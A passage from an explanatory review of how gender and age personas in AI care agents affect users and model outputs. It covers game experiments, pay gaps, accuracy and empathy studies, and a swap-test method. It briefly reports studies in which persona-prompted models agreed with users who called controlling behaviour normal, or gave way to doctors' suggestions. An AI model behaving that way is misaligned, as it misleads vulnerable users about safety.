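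- *Mutual benefit.* The player cooperates and expects the partner to cooperate too.
- *Exploitation.* The player expects cooperation and defects to take the 100 points.
- *Distrust.* The player expects the partner to defect, and so defects as well. (Greed can also lead to this combination, since defecting pays more whatever the partner does.)
- *Unconditional cooperation.* The player cooperates despite expecting the partner to defect, perhaps on principle or by mistake.

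Across human and AI partners combined, participants cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male. When they defected, their motive was exploitation in 48.6% of cases against female partners and 18.4% against male ones. With AI partners alone, they cooperated with 55.0% of female bots and 40.3% of male ones, a smaller but still large gap. Exploitation made up a bigger share of defections against female AI than against any other kind of partner.

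It would be easy to conclude that people are keener to take advantage of a female partner. The picture changes if we work out the share of all rounds, rather than just the share of defections:

| What the participant expected and did | Female partner | Male partner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation, cooperated | 53% | 29% |
| Expected cooperation, defected (exploitation) | 20% | 11% |
| Expected defection, defected (distrust) | 21% | 49% |
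| Expected defection, cooperated | 6% | 11% |

Participants exploited female partners nearly twice as often as male ones (20% against 11%), but they also expected cooperation from 73% of female partners and only 40% of male ones. When they expected cooperation, they exploited partners of both genders at the same rate, about 28%. The gender label therefore seems to have changed how often participants expected cooperation, rather than how willing they were to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate. Overall, participants still defected less often against female partners (41% of rounds) than against male ones (60%).

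Participants seem to have exaggerated a real difference. Women in the experiment cooperated about 52% of the time and men about 45%, a gap of 7 points, but participants expected a gap of 33 points between partners labelled female and male. The bots' gender labels had no bearing on how they played, since all of them played at random.

Bazazi and colleagues told participants that each bot had chosen its gender on the basis of its experience with the game. This may have encouraged participants to treat the label as a clue, since they could reasonably infer that a bot calling itself female played more cooperatively. Nobody gives users of a health app a similar reason to infer Molly's behaviour from her name, so the effect there may well be smaller.

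The published tests also treat every decision as if a different person had made it. This matters little for the main result about AI, because each participant met exactly one female bot and one male bot. The 14.7-point gap between them is more than four times its standard error (the typical error due to chance), and the overlap between the two groups would usually make such a test too cautious. The combined figures for humans and AI count each person twice per gender, but even if we count each pair of decisions as one, the gap is over five times its standard error. The finding that women cooperated more than men is less secure, since one man who always defected would count as many separate defections. (The paper also reports enormous test statistics from 100 simulations, but these grow with the number of simulations, so they say little about the strength of the evidence.)

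### Johan and Johanna

*There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a University of Limerick study, published in October 2026 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with a chatbot, a faceless desk robot and a human-like assistant that sat beside them. All the assistants ran on the same language model. Participants then divided real money between themselves and the assistants.

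People gave less money to a human-like assistant named Johanna than to one named Johan, according to Loupia (2026), in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*. The assistant was Johan for 93 people and Johanna for the other 96, and both received more than a desk robot. Tilo (2026), in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, quotes the paper as reporting that Johanna received 10.25% less and that both women and men gave her less.

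The 10.25% figure probably understates the gap between Johanna's pay and Johan's. Loupia gives the difference as 42 centimes out of a pot of 4 Swiss francs, which is about 10% of the pot. It can't be 10.25% of Johan's pay, because he would then have received about 4.10 francs, more than the pot contained. If people gave Johan half the pot, Johanna received about 21% less than he did.

Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reports that people tend to trust male agents more, but the passage Tilo quotes from the paper reports no significant differences in trust or in credit for the work. A persona can therefore affect how generously people treat an agent without detectably affecting how much they trust it, so a care service that measured only trust would miss the effect.

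The participants said in interviews that they had no preference for an assistant with male or female attributes. They may have been sincere, since each of them met only Johan or Johanna and never had to decide whether to pay Johanna less than Johan. The gap appears only when researchers compare the two groups.

Something other than gender could explain the gap. Participants also found Johanna less human-like than Johan, and they paid human-like assistants more in general. If her face or movements were slightly less convincing, she might have earned less for that reason alone. Earlier research that Bazazi and colleagues cite found that people usually see female bots as *more* human than male ones, which makes it a little more likely that something about her avatar was off. Small details of appearance could plausibly matter. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes earlier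 research in a virtual workspace with agents also named Johan and Johanna, whose distinctive faces, human bodies and clothes evoked emotional responses like those people have to a real person. An experiment with ten male and ten female avatars could separate the effect of gender from the quirks of two characters.

### An agent's apparent age

Few experiments present the same agent as young and as old and then measure warmth, competence and trust. This gap is serious because care services often design agents for older people and have to give any face or voice an apparent age.

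If people stereotype older agents as kindly but in decline, they should find them warmer but trust their advice less, whereas if they associate age with experience, they should trust that advice more. In the Dutch experiment, Egbert seemed more authoritative than Sylvia but not significantly friendlier, which fits the association with experience better than the stereotype of decline. But the difference could also be due to sex, since a man might seem more authoritative than a woman at any age.

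Goodman's dissertation, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, studies this question in medical triage, where a voice assistant advises people about their symptoms. Goodman observes that companies disproportionately give voice assistants a younger female voice. People have therefore had far more experience with such voices, which complicates any comparison between voices. If people trust a young woman's voice more, the reason may be a stereotype about young women or simply familiarity.

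The effect of an agent's age could also depend on its gender. For example, an older male agent may seem like a senior doctor and an older female agent like a grandmother, so a service that tested only older male agents would learn little about how users would respond to an older female one.

### Insults and sexual remarks

The best-known evidence that people abuse female agents comes from chat logs. *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) found that chatbots presented as female attracted more sexual remarks and swearing than those presented as male. Logs record what people actually typed, which is a great advantage here because few people would admit to such abuse in a questionnaire. But users choose which chatbot to talk to, so people looking for sexual conversation may seek out the female ones, and the chatbots also differ in what they say.

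Those differences may matter a lot. The researchers quoted in *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?* argue that companies make voice assistants seem feminine partly by making them submissive. If users insult a female assistant that always apologises, they may be reacting to its submissiveness as much as to its gender. For their own experiment, the researchers built assistants that made mistakes on purpose and gave them a feminine, masculine or neutral voice, which allows a kind of comparison that chat logs don't.

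Apart from any wider harm, a care service has a practical reason to check for abuse, because it can inflate measures of an agent's success. Conversation length and word count are common measures of engagement and disclosure, and a user who sends an agent sexual messages for half an hour would score highly on both. If a female persona attracts more of these messages, it could look more successful than it is.

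### When the benefit is the stereotype

Suppose that users tell Molly more than they tell Robert because they expect women to be gentler than men. The service benefits from the longer answers, but it would lose this benefit if users stopped believing the stereotype.

The experiments suggest that the same expectation can both help and hurt an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, expecting female partners to be nice led some people to cooperate with them and others to exploit them. In Videira and DeAndrea's experiment, the most feminine assistants did best on feminine tasks and worst on masculine ones. A service that relies on Molly's supposed gentleness should expect some users to test how much she will tolerate, and others to doubt her when she explains a dose.

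The stereotype may matter only at the start. A user might confide in Molly on the first day because she is a woman, and come back on the tenth because her questions are good. A gentle Robert could then do as well. The Dutch experiment offers some support for this, since most older people no longer preferred Sylvia or Egbert after a short conversation with each. In the text experiment by Han and colleagues, descriptions of competence also influenced people, while gender labels had no significant effect, so people seem to use better information when they have it. But if many users never come back after the first day, the persona still matters, and its benefit still comes from the stereotype.

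A persona can also help for reasons other than gender stereotypes. The main possibilities are that users see the persona as similar to themselves or feel safer with it, and each leads to predictions that we can compare with those based on stereotypes.

The evidence that similarity explains the benefit is weak. If it did, women would respond better to Molly and men to Robert. But men in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated with 48% of female bots and only 36% of male ones, and both men and women paid Johanna less than Johan. Matching the agent's gender to the user's also did not make Lim, Schmälzle and Bente's (2024) virtual-reality health adviser significantly more likeable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, women favoured female bots by more than men did (17 percentage points against 12), which might include a small effect of similarity. But Bazazi and colleagues found no significant interaction between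 the participant's gender and the bot's, so the difference could be chance.

Similarity may still matter for traits other than gender. Most of the Black men in Maxim and colleagues' survey chose a Black health assistant, and the chatbot characters whose stories included the user's worry created more rapport than chatbots without such a story. Neither result requires users to believe that one group is better at caring.

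Safety, by contrast, should matter a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others. The clearest example is the hesitant woman in Lahore who felt more comfortable with a menstrual health chatbot that sounded female. A rule against discussing her body with men would be enough to explain her preference, even if she didn't believe that women are kinder or know more. The same is true of a patient who can't talk to a male face because a man abused her. A service can give these users a female agent without suggesting anything about women in general.

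It isn't always clear whether a user's preference reflects a need for safety or a stereotype. Participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma expected about 60% of male partners to defect, though nobody in the game had given them a reason to. Someone who avoids Robert out of a vague sense that men can't be trusted is also relying on a stereotype. Her wish to avoid him may still deserve respect, but it differs from the wish of someone who has learned from experience to be wary.

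A service can't tell from an average effect which of these explanations applies to its users. Liao's gap of 0.14 standard deviations between female and male agents could arise because everyone mildly believes that women listen better. It could equally arise because one user in ten finds it very hard to talk to a male agent and gains 1.4 standard deviations from a female one, while the other nine don't care. In the first case, giving everyone Molly exploits the stereotype for a very small benefit per person. In the second, the service could get the whole benefit by offering a choice, so it would have no reason to assign Molly to the other users.

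## Does a demographic persona change what the language model itself says?

Liao could turn Molly into Jake without changing a word of the script. But with a language model, a persona that the designer intended only as a friendly label can also affect the advice.

### Where the difference comes from

A language model learns from a huge collection of text which words are likely to follow others. If its instructions begin "You are a woman of 65", it becomes more likely to use words that tend to go with descriptions of such women. But women of 65 seldom mention their age and sex in what they write, so a phrase like "a 65-year-old woman" is at least as likely to come from somebody writing about her.

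Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that a model will often portray a group as outsiders see it. They also argue that training rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical answer and hides the differences within the group. They tested the first claim on four models from 2023, including GPT-4, by comparing the models' answers with those of people from various groups and those of other people imagining that they belonged to those groups. On questions where identity is relevant, such as views on immigration, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 26 of 48 comparisons for the "woman" persona and 27 of 48 for "Generation Z". In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, told to be a person with impaired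 vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

The effect disappeared on narrow tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive. A counselling conversation is much more open-ended, so it probably leaves more room for stereotypes. However, Wang and colleagues' argument covers only training to predict online text. Developers now add a lot of other training, which could weaken both tendencies.

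Recent models still show these associations. In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The men in the stories had plans and ambitions, while the women had emotions and people to care for. The study looked at story characters rather than personas, but a model speaking as a woman draws on the same associations.

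### Accuracy

The first large study of how personas affect a model's abilities found that they can seriously harm performance, though gender accounted for little of the harm. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas and questions from 24 test sets in fields such as mathematics, law and medicine. They worded the persona instruction in three ways, ran each version three times and averaged the results. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 answered that physical disability does not affect mathematical ability. When told to be a physically disabled person, it often declined to answer questions, citing the disability, and its scores were 33% lower on average than with an able-bodied persona.

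Gupta and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT-3.5 the persona of "a man" or "a woman" didn't significantly lower its overall accuracy, although Llama 2 showed more gender bias. They didn't test age. The newest model they tested, GPT-4-Turbo, did worse with 42% of the personas, compared with 80% and 100% for two versions of ChatGPT-3.5. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

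Other researchers at the time worried about caricature, which can mislead even if it contains no stereotype, because it makes everyone in a group sound alike (*CoMPosT*, 2023). An older man who brings up his grandchildren in every reply would be a caricature, even though many older men have grandchildren.

In the strongest recent models, the choice of demographic persona hardly affects factual accuracy. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of frontier models differed by at most 0.8 percentage points across ten personas. In weaker models, the effect of adding a persona was less predictable. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy. In one model with a baseline of 93.2%, every persona lowered accuracy by five or six points, so adding a persona can reduce accuracy even when the choice of persona makes little difference.

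Age seems to matter just as little on tasks with a right answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a small pilot in which four models judged 60 portraits while playing a typical person in their 20s or 60s. No persona changed accuracy by more than 3.8 points compared with the neutral prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 90.0% as the older person and 87.5% as the younger one, a gap of one or two portraits.

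Brennan and Cheong also found that the facts stayed the same across their seventeen characters, but the advice differed slightly. They asked two characters, one sceptical and one earnest, about a colleague who kept taking credit for the user's work. Both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same words for it, but only the sceptical character advised collecting evidence before going to a manager. A user who got the earnest character would have missed a useful precaution, and a test of accuracy would not have detected the difference because neither answer was wrong.

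### Comfort and advice

The most direct evidence on whether a female persona comforts people more comes from three small models. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, took 200 posts by people seeking support online and had each model reply after an instruction such as "You are a female" or "You are a male". A classifier then scored how far each reply acknowledged the person's feelings, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (explicitly). The table shows the change from the score with "You are a person":

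| Model | Female persona | Male persona | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.030 | −0.070 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.055 | −0.280 | 0.225 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.030 | −0.165 | 0.135 |

All three models acknowledged feelings more with a female persona than with a male one. Most of the gap comes from the male persona lowering the score, since the female persona scored slightly below "a person" in two of the models. A designer who made the counsellor a woman to add warmth would have gained almost nothing over leaving gender out, whereas "an empathetic person" raised the score by 0.10 to 0.18.

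Ha and colleagues give no margin of error for these gaps. The margin for another persona on Llama was about 0.075 either way, so Qwen's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, while Llama's is closer to that margin. The study also used a classifier in place of human judgement, and all three models are much weaker than those a service would probably use today. Fadaei and colleagues tested current models, and people described replies from feminine personas as warm but sometimes as annoying or infantilising. GPT-5.5 seemed to exaggerate less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5.

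It is unclear whether a female persona also directs people less. Ha and colleagues found only small gender differences in how often the models asked questions or interpreted the person's situation, and they did not count instructions. We know more about the effect of roles. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares a model's usual emotional support with its replies as a friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations. The therapist more often offered another way to see the situation (+0.22) and less often endorsed the user's own view (−0.10), while the friend did the reverse (−0.08 and +0.21). If "Robert, 62" is a retired therapist and "Molly, 28" is a friendly student, a difference in how often they challenge users may be due to their roles, not their age or gender.

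Designers can also make the characters differ by describing the female one as warmer. Brennan and Cheong warn that this could make her less reliable, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more inclined to agree with users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports the same finding. That evidence concerns training, though, and describing a character as warm in a prompt may do less harm.

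### Older personas

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five small models respond to somebody in 100 social situations, such as a worker asking a manager to approve a presentation. They varied the identities of the model's persona and the person it was talking to, including whether each was young, middle-aged or old. Across all the traits they varied, the persona's identity changed the replies more than the other person's did. Telling a coach that it is 62 may therefore change its replies more than telling it that the user is 70.

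An older persona can also change how a model judges a situation. Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, asked 17 models to rate how pleasant 900 pictures were as a young, middle-aged or older adult, changing only the words for age in the prompt. Sixteen of the models rated the pictures as less pleasant on average when answering as an older adult, and the models' descriptions mentioned memory and vulnerability more often. The average shift was small, at most 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. But for 54 pictures that people found pleasant despite their sensitive content, the models' ratings fell by 0.85 points, whereas older people had rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than younger people did.

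Only 41 of the 822 human raters were 60 or over, so the figure for real older people is rough. Even so, the models tended to agree with one another about which pictures an older person would see differently (an average correlation of 0.43) and hardly agreed with the human raters (0.03, after allowing for how pleasant each picture was). We would expect this if the models had learned a common idea of old age from text by other people. Newer models are not reliably better. The average shift was close to zero in Qwen3.8-27B, but 0.12 points in Claude Opus 5 and 0.17 in Grok 4.6.

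Rating pictures is very different from counselling. If the result also holds in counselling, an older persona might treat a user's retirement or house move as sadder than the user does. None of these studies counted hedges, so it is still unknown whether an older counsellor persona hedges more.

### Recognising danger

None of the studies here tested whether changing a counsellor's age or gender makes a model miss a medical emergency or a threat of suicide, which would matter far more than a change in tone. Ha and colleagues removed posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm before they began.

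The nearest evidence concerns medical roles. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical models to act as an emergency doctor or nurse and decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. With these personas, accuracy rose by about 20 points on emergency cases and fell by about 10 on routine ones. This is probably because the personas made the models treat more cases of both kinds as urgent.

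Abdullahi and colleagues also compared a "bold" doctor with a "cautious" one. In one model the cautious doctor called 72% of cases emergencies and the bold one 69%, but in two others the bold doctor did so more often. Even the word "cautious" had no predictable effect on caution, so designers can't safely guess how "62-year-old woman" will change a model's answers.

*Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a test that varied the model's own gender. The models read clinical cases and judged whether the patient's gender was relevant. In cardiology, Llama 3.1 8B rated it relevant in 23.1% of cases with a female persona and 30.8% with a male one. Those percentages match 3 and 4 cases out of 13, so the gap may be a single case. GPT-4.1's answers varied less with the persona's gender.

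Companion apps raise a different danger, that the model will agree with a user who describes controlling behaviour as normal. Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *AI Will Always Love You*, told Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to be the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. They then asked whether certain acts were controlling or abusive, sometimes with a hint from the user towards the right or wrong answer. In Llama 3, the boyfriends and husbands were swayed most, especially over controlling behaviour, and the female personas least, the opposite of what a stereotype of submissive women would predict. In Llama 2, personas were generally less swayed than the same model without one. The experiment repeated each prompt only about three times, so the details could change in a larger test, but it does show that a persona can affect a safety judgement.

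### When the user's own words matter

A model can also respond to signs of the user's gender. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and rewrote each in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. Four older models, including GPT-4, tended to answer requests in the first style in plainer, less formal language. The models' copying of the user's style explained only part of the difference.

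Adding a man's or woman's name to the request had no effect. Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models may treat style as a sign of gender, but this result makes it at least as likely that they respond to the style itself, whoever is writing. Even then, women would get plainer answers more often than men. Plainer answers might even help in health advice, provided they leave nothing out.

Other results don't show a simple bias against women. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with a female doctor 7.6% of the time and with a male doctor 5.0% of the time. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) finds mostly tiny differences between users of different ages, some of which reversed depending on whether the user stated an age or the chat history implied it. Treatment advice may be more sensitive. In *The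 MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), changes to a patient's gender or writing style affected models' recommendations more than those of human annotators.

An agent that adapts its persona to the user could add to these effects. Suppose it guesses from a hesitant message that the user is a woman and switches to a warm female persona. The hesitant style may already have made the answer plainer, and the new persona may change it again. A man who writes hesitantly would get the same treatment, and neither user would know why. There is little evidence that such guessing helps. In the *Mind the Style* (2026) experiment, women did not benefit significantly more than men from a friendly chatbot, and the researchers reject a rule that gives women a friendly style and men a direct one.

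### How to run a swap test

A service can test how a persona affects its own model's replies by changing only the persona and comparing the results. Brennan and Cheong propose this kind of check for gender. Suppose a service collects 200 messages like those its users send, and writes four versions of one counsellor description: a woman of 28, a woman of 62, a man of 28 and a man of 62. The model answers every message five times in each version, always in a new conversation, which gives 200 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 replies. The 20 replies to each message form a matched set, so no persona can look better because it got easier messages.

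The five repeats show how much replies vary by chance. Suppose that one message reads "I stopped my tablets on Friday because they make me dizzy", and that raters score how far each reply acknowledges the user's feelings, from 0 to 2 (the scores are invented):

| Persona | Scores of the five replies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 28 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.6 |
| Woman, 62 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.4 |
| Man, 28 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
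| Man, 62 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 2 | 1.0 |

The women average 1.5 and the men 1.1, so the gender gap is 0.4. The older personas average 1.2 and the younger ones 1.4, so the age gap is −0.2. Scores within a row share a persona and a message, so they differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.57. The typical error in a gap between two averages of ten replies is therefore 0.57 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.25. The larger gap, 0.4, is only 1.6 times that, so this message alone can't establish that either gap is more than chance.

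The service then averages the gender gaps from all 200 messages. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.32 (combining 0.25 from chance and 0.2 because the persona matters more for some messages than others), the typical error of the average is 0.32/√200, or 0.023. An average gap of 0.10, like the one Ha and colleagues found in Llama, would be more than four times that error and very unlikely to be chance. To check this without a formula, the service can toss a coin for each message, swap the labels "woman" and "man" if it lands heads, and recalculate the average gap. Chance is a poor explanation if 10,000 rounds almost never produce a gap as large as the real one.

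Adding messages would reduce the typical error more than adding repeats. For the same total of 40,000 replies, collecting fifty replies per persona instead of five would cut the error from 0.023 to 0.015, while using ten times as many messages would cut it to 0.007.

The service should score style separately from substance. Style includes length, formality and words like "sweetie". Substance includes whether the reply gives a clear instruction, hedges, endorses the user's view, gets the facts right and recommends urgent help when the user needs it. The service should choose the most important of these measures in advance, since a few would probably differ by chance. Raters shouldn't know which persona wrote a reply, and somebody should remove names and endearments before the raters score its substance. A language model can do most of the scoring if people check a sample, as Tan and Lee did.

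Testing whether the personas recognise danger equally well takes more messages than the other comparisons. If 40 of the 200 messages contain a sign of danger, the male and female personas each produce 400 replies to them. If the model recognises the danger about 95% of the time and the misses are spread evenly over the messages, the measured gap between the two personas will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. The test could then easily fail to detect that one persona misses two more cases in every hundred than the other. A service should therefore write several hundred messages that contain a sign of danger, and read every miss as well as counting them.

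A fifth version with no age or gender would show whether a gap arises because the female persona is warmer or the male one colder. This baseline would not be perfectly neutral, though. Fadaei and colleagues found that people rated a model told to be "neither masculine nor feminine" as slightly masculine (2.73 on a scale from 0 to 6, with a midpoint of 3), and Tan and Lee's models changed their replies least when given personas such as middle-aged men.

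The wording of the persona also matters. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) describes three ways of telling a model that it is a native speaker of a language. The main effects varied in size across the three, but not in direction. A service should therefore repeat the test with several phrasings and with the names it plans to use. It should also place some of the test messages late in a long conversation, because models tend to drift back towards their usual character, and a difference in the first reply may be gone by the twentieth.

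## Do personas in care reinforce stereotypes about people?

A service can use a swap test to check whether Molly and Robert give the same advice, but not whether talking to Molly changes what people expect of women. The best-known objection to giving agents a gender is that it could change those expectations, affecting people who may never use the agent, such as nurses, care workers and the daughters of ageing parents.

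### The case against obliging female agents

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made the objection famous in 2019 with its report *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title is how Apple's assistant Siri, whose default voice was female, used to answer users' insults. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO objected to assistants that combine a woman's name or voice with a submissive manner. TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN* quotes the report's warning that such assistants present women as "obliging, docile and eager-to-please helpers". Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director of gender equality at the time, argued that programmed subservience affects how people talk to female voices and gives women a model for responding to requests.

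The argument is strongest for care. Women already do most care work, much of it unpaid. A female care agent is available at any hour, needs no rest and gets nothing in return. People who get used to this may come to think that looking after others comes naturally to women and takes no effort. They may then expect such care from their female relatives and undervalue nurses. This effect can build up over many conversations without any designer intending it. Because the harm falls on people outside the conversation, a service that measured only its users' satisfaction and symptoms would not detect it.

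Later critics have extended the charge of stereotyping, objecting less to the number of female machines than to their roles. In *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (UTS, 2026), Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, contrasts Siri with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for doctors that had a male voice. In her view, the message is that "women serve and men instruct". She wants the law to treat gendered harm as high-risk and make companies show that they have minimised it. Hook and Sassine (2026), in *He, her, they robot*, argue that submissive female companions could encourage violence against women. They also cite a count of AI characters in science fiction, in which males outnumbered females two to one. The fictional supercomputers tend to be male and the assistants female.

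### How care agents come to be young women

Researchers tend to make care agents female. *Embodied Conversational Agents Providing Motivational Interviewing to Improve Health-Related Behaviors* (Mercado, Espinosa-Curiel and Martínez-Miranda, 2023) reviewed 14 studies of agents that encouraged people to drink less, exercise more or otherwise look after their health. Nine studies used only female characters, five used both female and male ones, and none used only male ones. If a coin toss had decided the gender in each of the nine, all nine would be female about once in 500 tries. Two of the nine agents advised women on their health before pregnancy, which is a good reason to use a female character, but the other seven would all be female by chance only once in 128 tries. Three of the five studies on drinking had characters of both genders, compared with two of the other nine studies. These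 were research agents from 2012 to 2022 that followed rules or a fixed script, so the count may not describe the products people use today.

UNESCO blamed the pattern on the shortage of women in technical teams, where by its count they make up 12% of AI researchers, but even an all-female team could arrive at a young female agent by following published research. In *An Embodied Conversational Agent in an eHealth Self-management Intervention*, ter Stal, Sloots and colleagues (2021) gave an agent called Sylvia to eleven patients, with a median age of 70, who had both chronic lung disease and heart failure. They made Sylvia female because earlier studies had found that people prefer agents that fit the stereotype of the task, and health advice is traditionally women's work. They made her young because research on self-management for chronically ill older people had found a preference for younger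 agents, perhaps because these seemed more attractive.

Designing agents around people's preferences can create a loop. Researchers ask people which agent they want for a health task, and somewhat more than half choose a woman. Designers cite the study and build a female agent. Patients who use it come to expect health agents to be female, and the next researchers record this expectation as a preference.

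Following the majority also exaggerates the original preference. Suppose 55% of users would rather have a female coach and 45% a male one, and 100 services each build the more popular one. All 100 coaches will be female, and users will see no sign that almost half of them preferred a male one. This is why the default persona, the one users get if they choose nothing, matters so much in this debate.

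There is good evidence for some parts of the loop. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of research on humanoid robots, reports that people almost always prefer female robots in service roles. Designers also act on such findings. For *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare*, Weßel, Ellerich-Groppe and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 German-speaking professionals who develop, sell, study or use care robots. One developer said that if research showed a female name increased acceptance, then "why not". *How Can I Help You?* found that people also expect agents in stereotypically female situations to be feminine. One German patient cited Siri as a reason to want a female assistant.

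None of these studies followed people over time to see whether using a female agent made them more likely to ask for one later. People may prefer female agents because of the nurses and mothers they have known, in which case the preference would persist whatever designers did. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, also asks whether the technology promotes bias or just reflects it.

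### From an agent to a person

Spillover is the transfer of attitudes or habits from dealings with agents to dealings with people. Four things have to happen before a care agent can do the harm that critics fear. Take a man who uses Molly for two months:

1. *Exposure.* He spends a lot of time with an obliging agent that he perceives as a woman.
2. *Association.* The ideas of "woman" and "carer" become more closely linked in his mind.
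3. *Generalisation.* He applies the link to real women as well as to software.
4. *Behaviour.* When his father falls ill, he assumes that his sister will do the caring, or he is ruder to a nurse than he would otherwise have been.

Exposure to female voice assistants is widespread. Vijeyarasa counts over 8 billion voice assistants in 2024, and PsyPost's *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology* (2022) describes an estimate that 90% of virtual assistants start out female. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, people mostly use voice assistants to answer questions or for tasks like playing music and setting reminders. For emotional support, people mostly turn to general-purpose chatbots, which they may or may not perceive as female, so it is unclear how much time anyone spends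 being cared for by a female agent.

A care agent is also obliging in a somewhat different way from Siri. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing are taught to be empathetic and to avoid confronting a client who resists, and six of the 14 studies reviewed by Mercado and colleagues used agents designed to avoid such confrontation. If designers give such an agent a woman's face, they create an accommodating woman, whether or not they mean to. But the agent also shows knowledge of health and helps people set goals, so users could just as well learn from it that women are experts.

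The best evidence on association and generalisation comes from an experiment with children. In *Gendered Robots Can Change Children’s Gender Stereotyping*, Song-Nichols and Young (2020) randomly assigned 45 American children aged 6 to 8 to watch one of two versions of a roughly 90-second cartoon about three female robots. In one version, the robots were a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary, with hobbies like knitting and traits like being loving and gentle. In the other, they were a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist, with hobbies like fixing cars. Before and after the cartoon, the children answered 12 questions about robots and 24 about people, such as whether only men, only women or both should be florists.

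Stereotyped answers rose from 46% to 52% among children who saw the traditional robots, and fell from 46% to 41% among the others. Either way, this is a change of about two answers out of 36. The odds of a stereotyped answer went up by a factor of 1.45 in the first group and down to 0.72 of their earlier level in the second. (The paper gives the margin of error for the increase as 1.37 to 1.87, but the lower figure is probably a misprint for about 1.12, since such margins are normally symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.)

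The groups still differed when the researchers left out the questions about robots (p = .002) and, separately, when they left out the jobs and hobbies that each child had just seen (p = .026). So the children did more than remember that the nurse in the cartoon was female.

This is direct evidence that fictional machines can change what children say about people, but the situation is very different from an adult talking to Molly. The children only watched the robots, and they answered straight afterwards, when some may have been guessing what the adults wanted to hear. Song-Nichols and Young did not expect such a short cartoon to have long-term effects, and they acknowledge that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. The other cartoon moved the answers by a similar amount in the opposite direction, so later cartoons may reverse the change.

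Research on human characters makes the result more plausible. *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls’ and Women’s Gender Stereotypes*, a review, describes an experiment in which eight- and nine-year-olds watched commercials showing women in either traditional roles, such as housewife, or non-traditional ones, such as doctor. Girls who saw the non-traditional roles reported less traditional attitudes. Most similar studies of girls in the review found an effect, but some did not.

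For adults, the direct test was still a plan in 2024. *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) proposes an experiment in which people work with a female, male or neutral agent that acts as either a personal assistant or an expert, and then communicate with a person. If people spoke less respectfully to a woman after giving orders to a female assistant than after consulting a female expert, that would be good evidence of spillover.

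In other experiments with adults, people exploited female-labelled bots more often and paid an agent named Johanna less than one named Johan. These results show people applying existing stereotypes to agents, but they don't show whether using such agents reinforces stereotypes about people.

A stereotype can also provoke resistance. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) reports a test of automated messages designed to counter gender stereotypes. Surprisingly, the group that saw stereotypes showed the lowest explicit bias, the kind that people admit to in a questionnaire. Perhaps adults are on their guard against a blunt stereotype but not against a subtle one, like a patient agent called Molly. Men had more explicit bias, and women had more implicit bias, which researchers measure indirectly. The two scores were unrelated within each sex, so an experiment on spillover could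 reach different conclusions depending on which kind of bias it measured.

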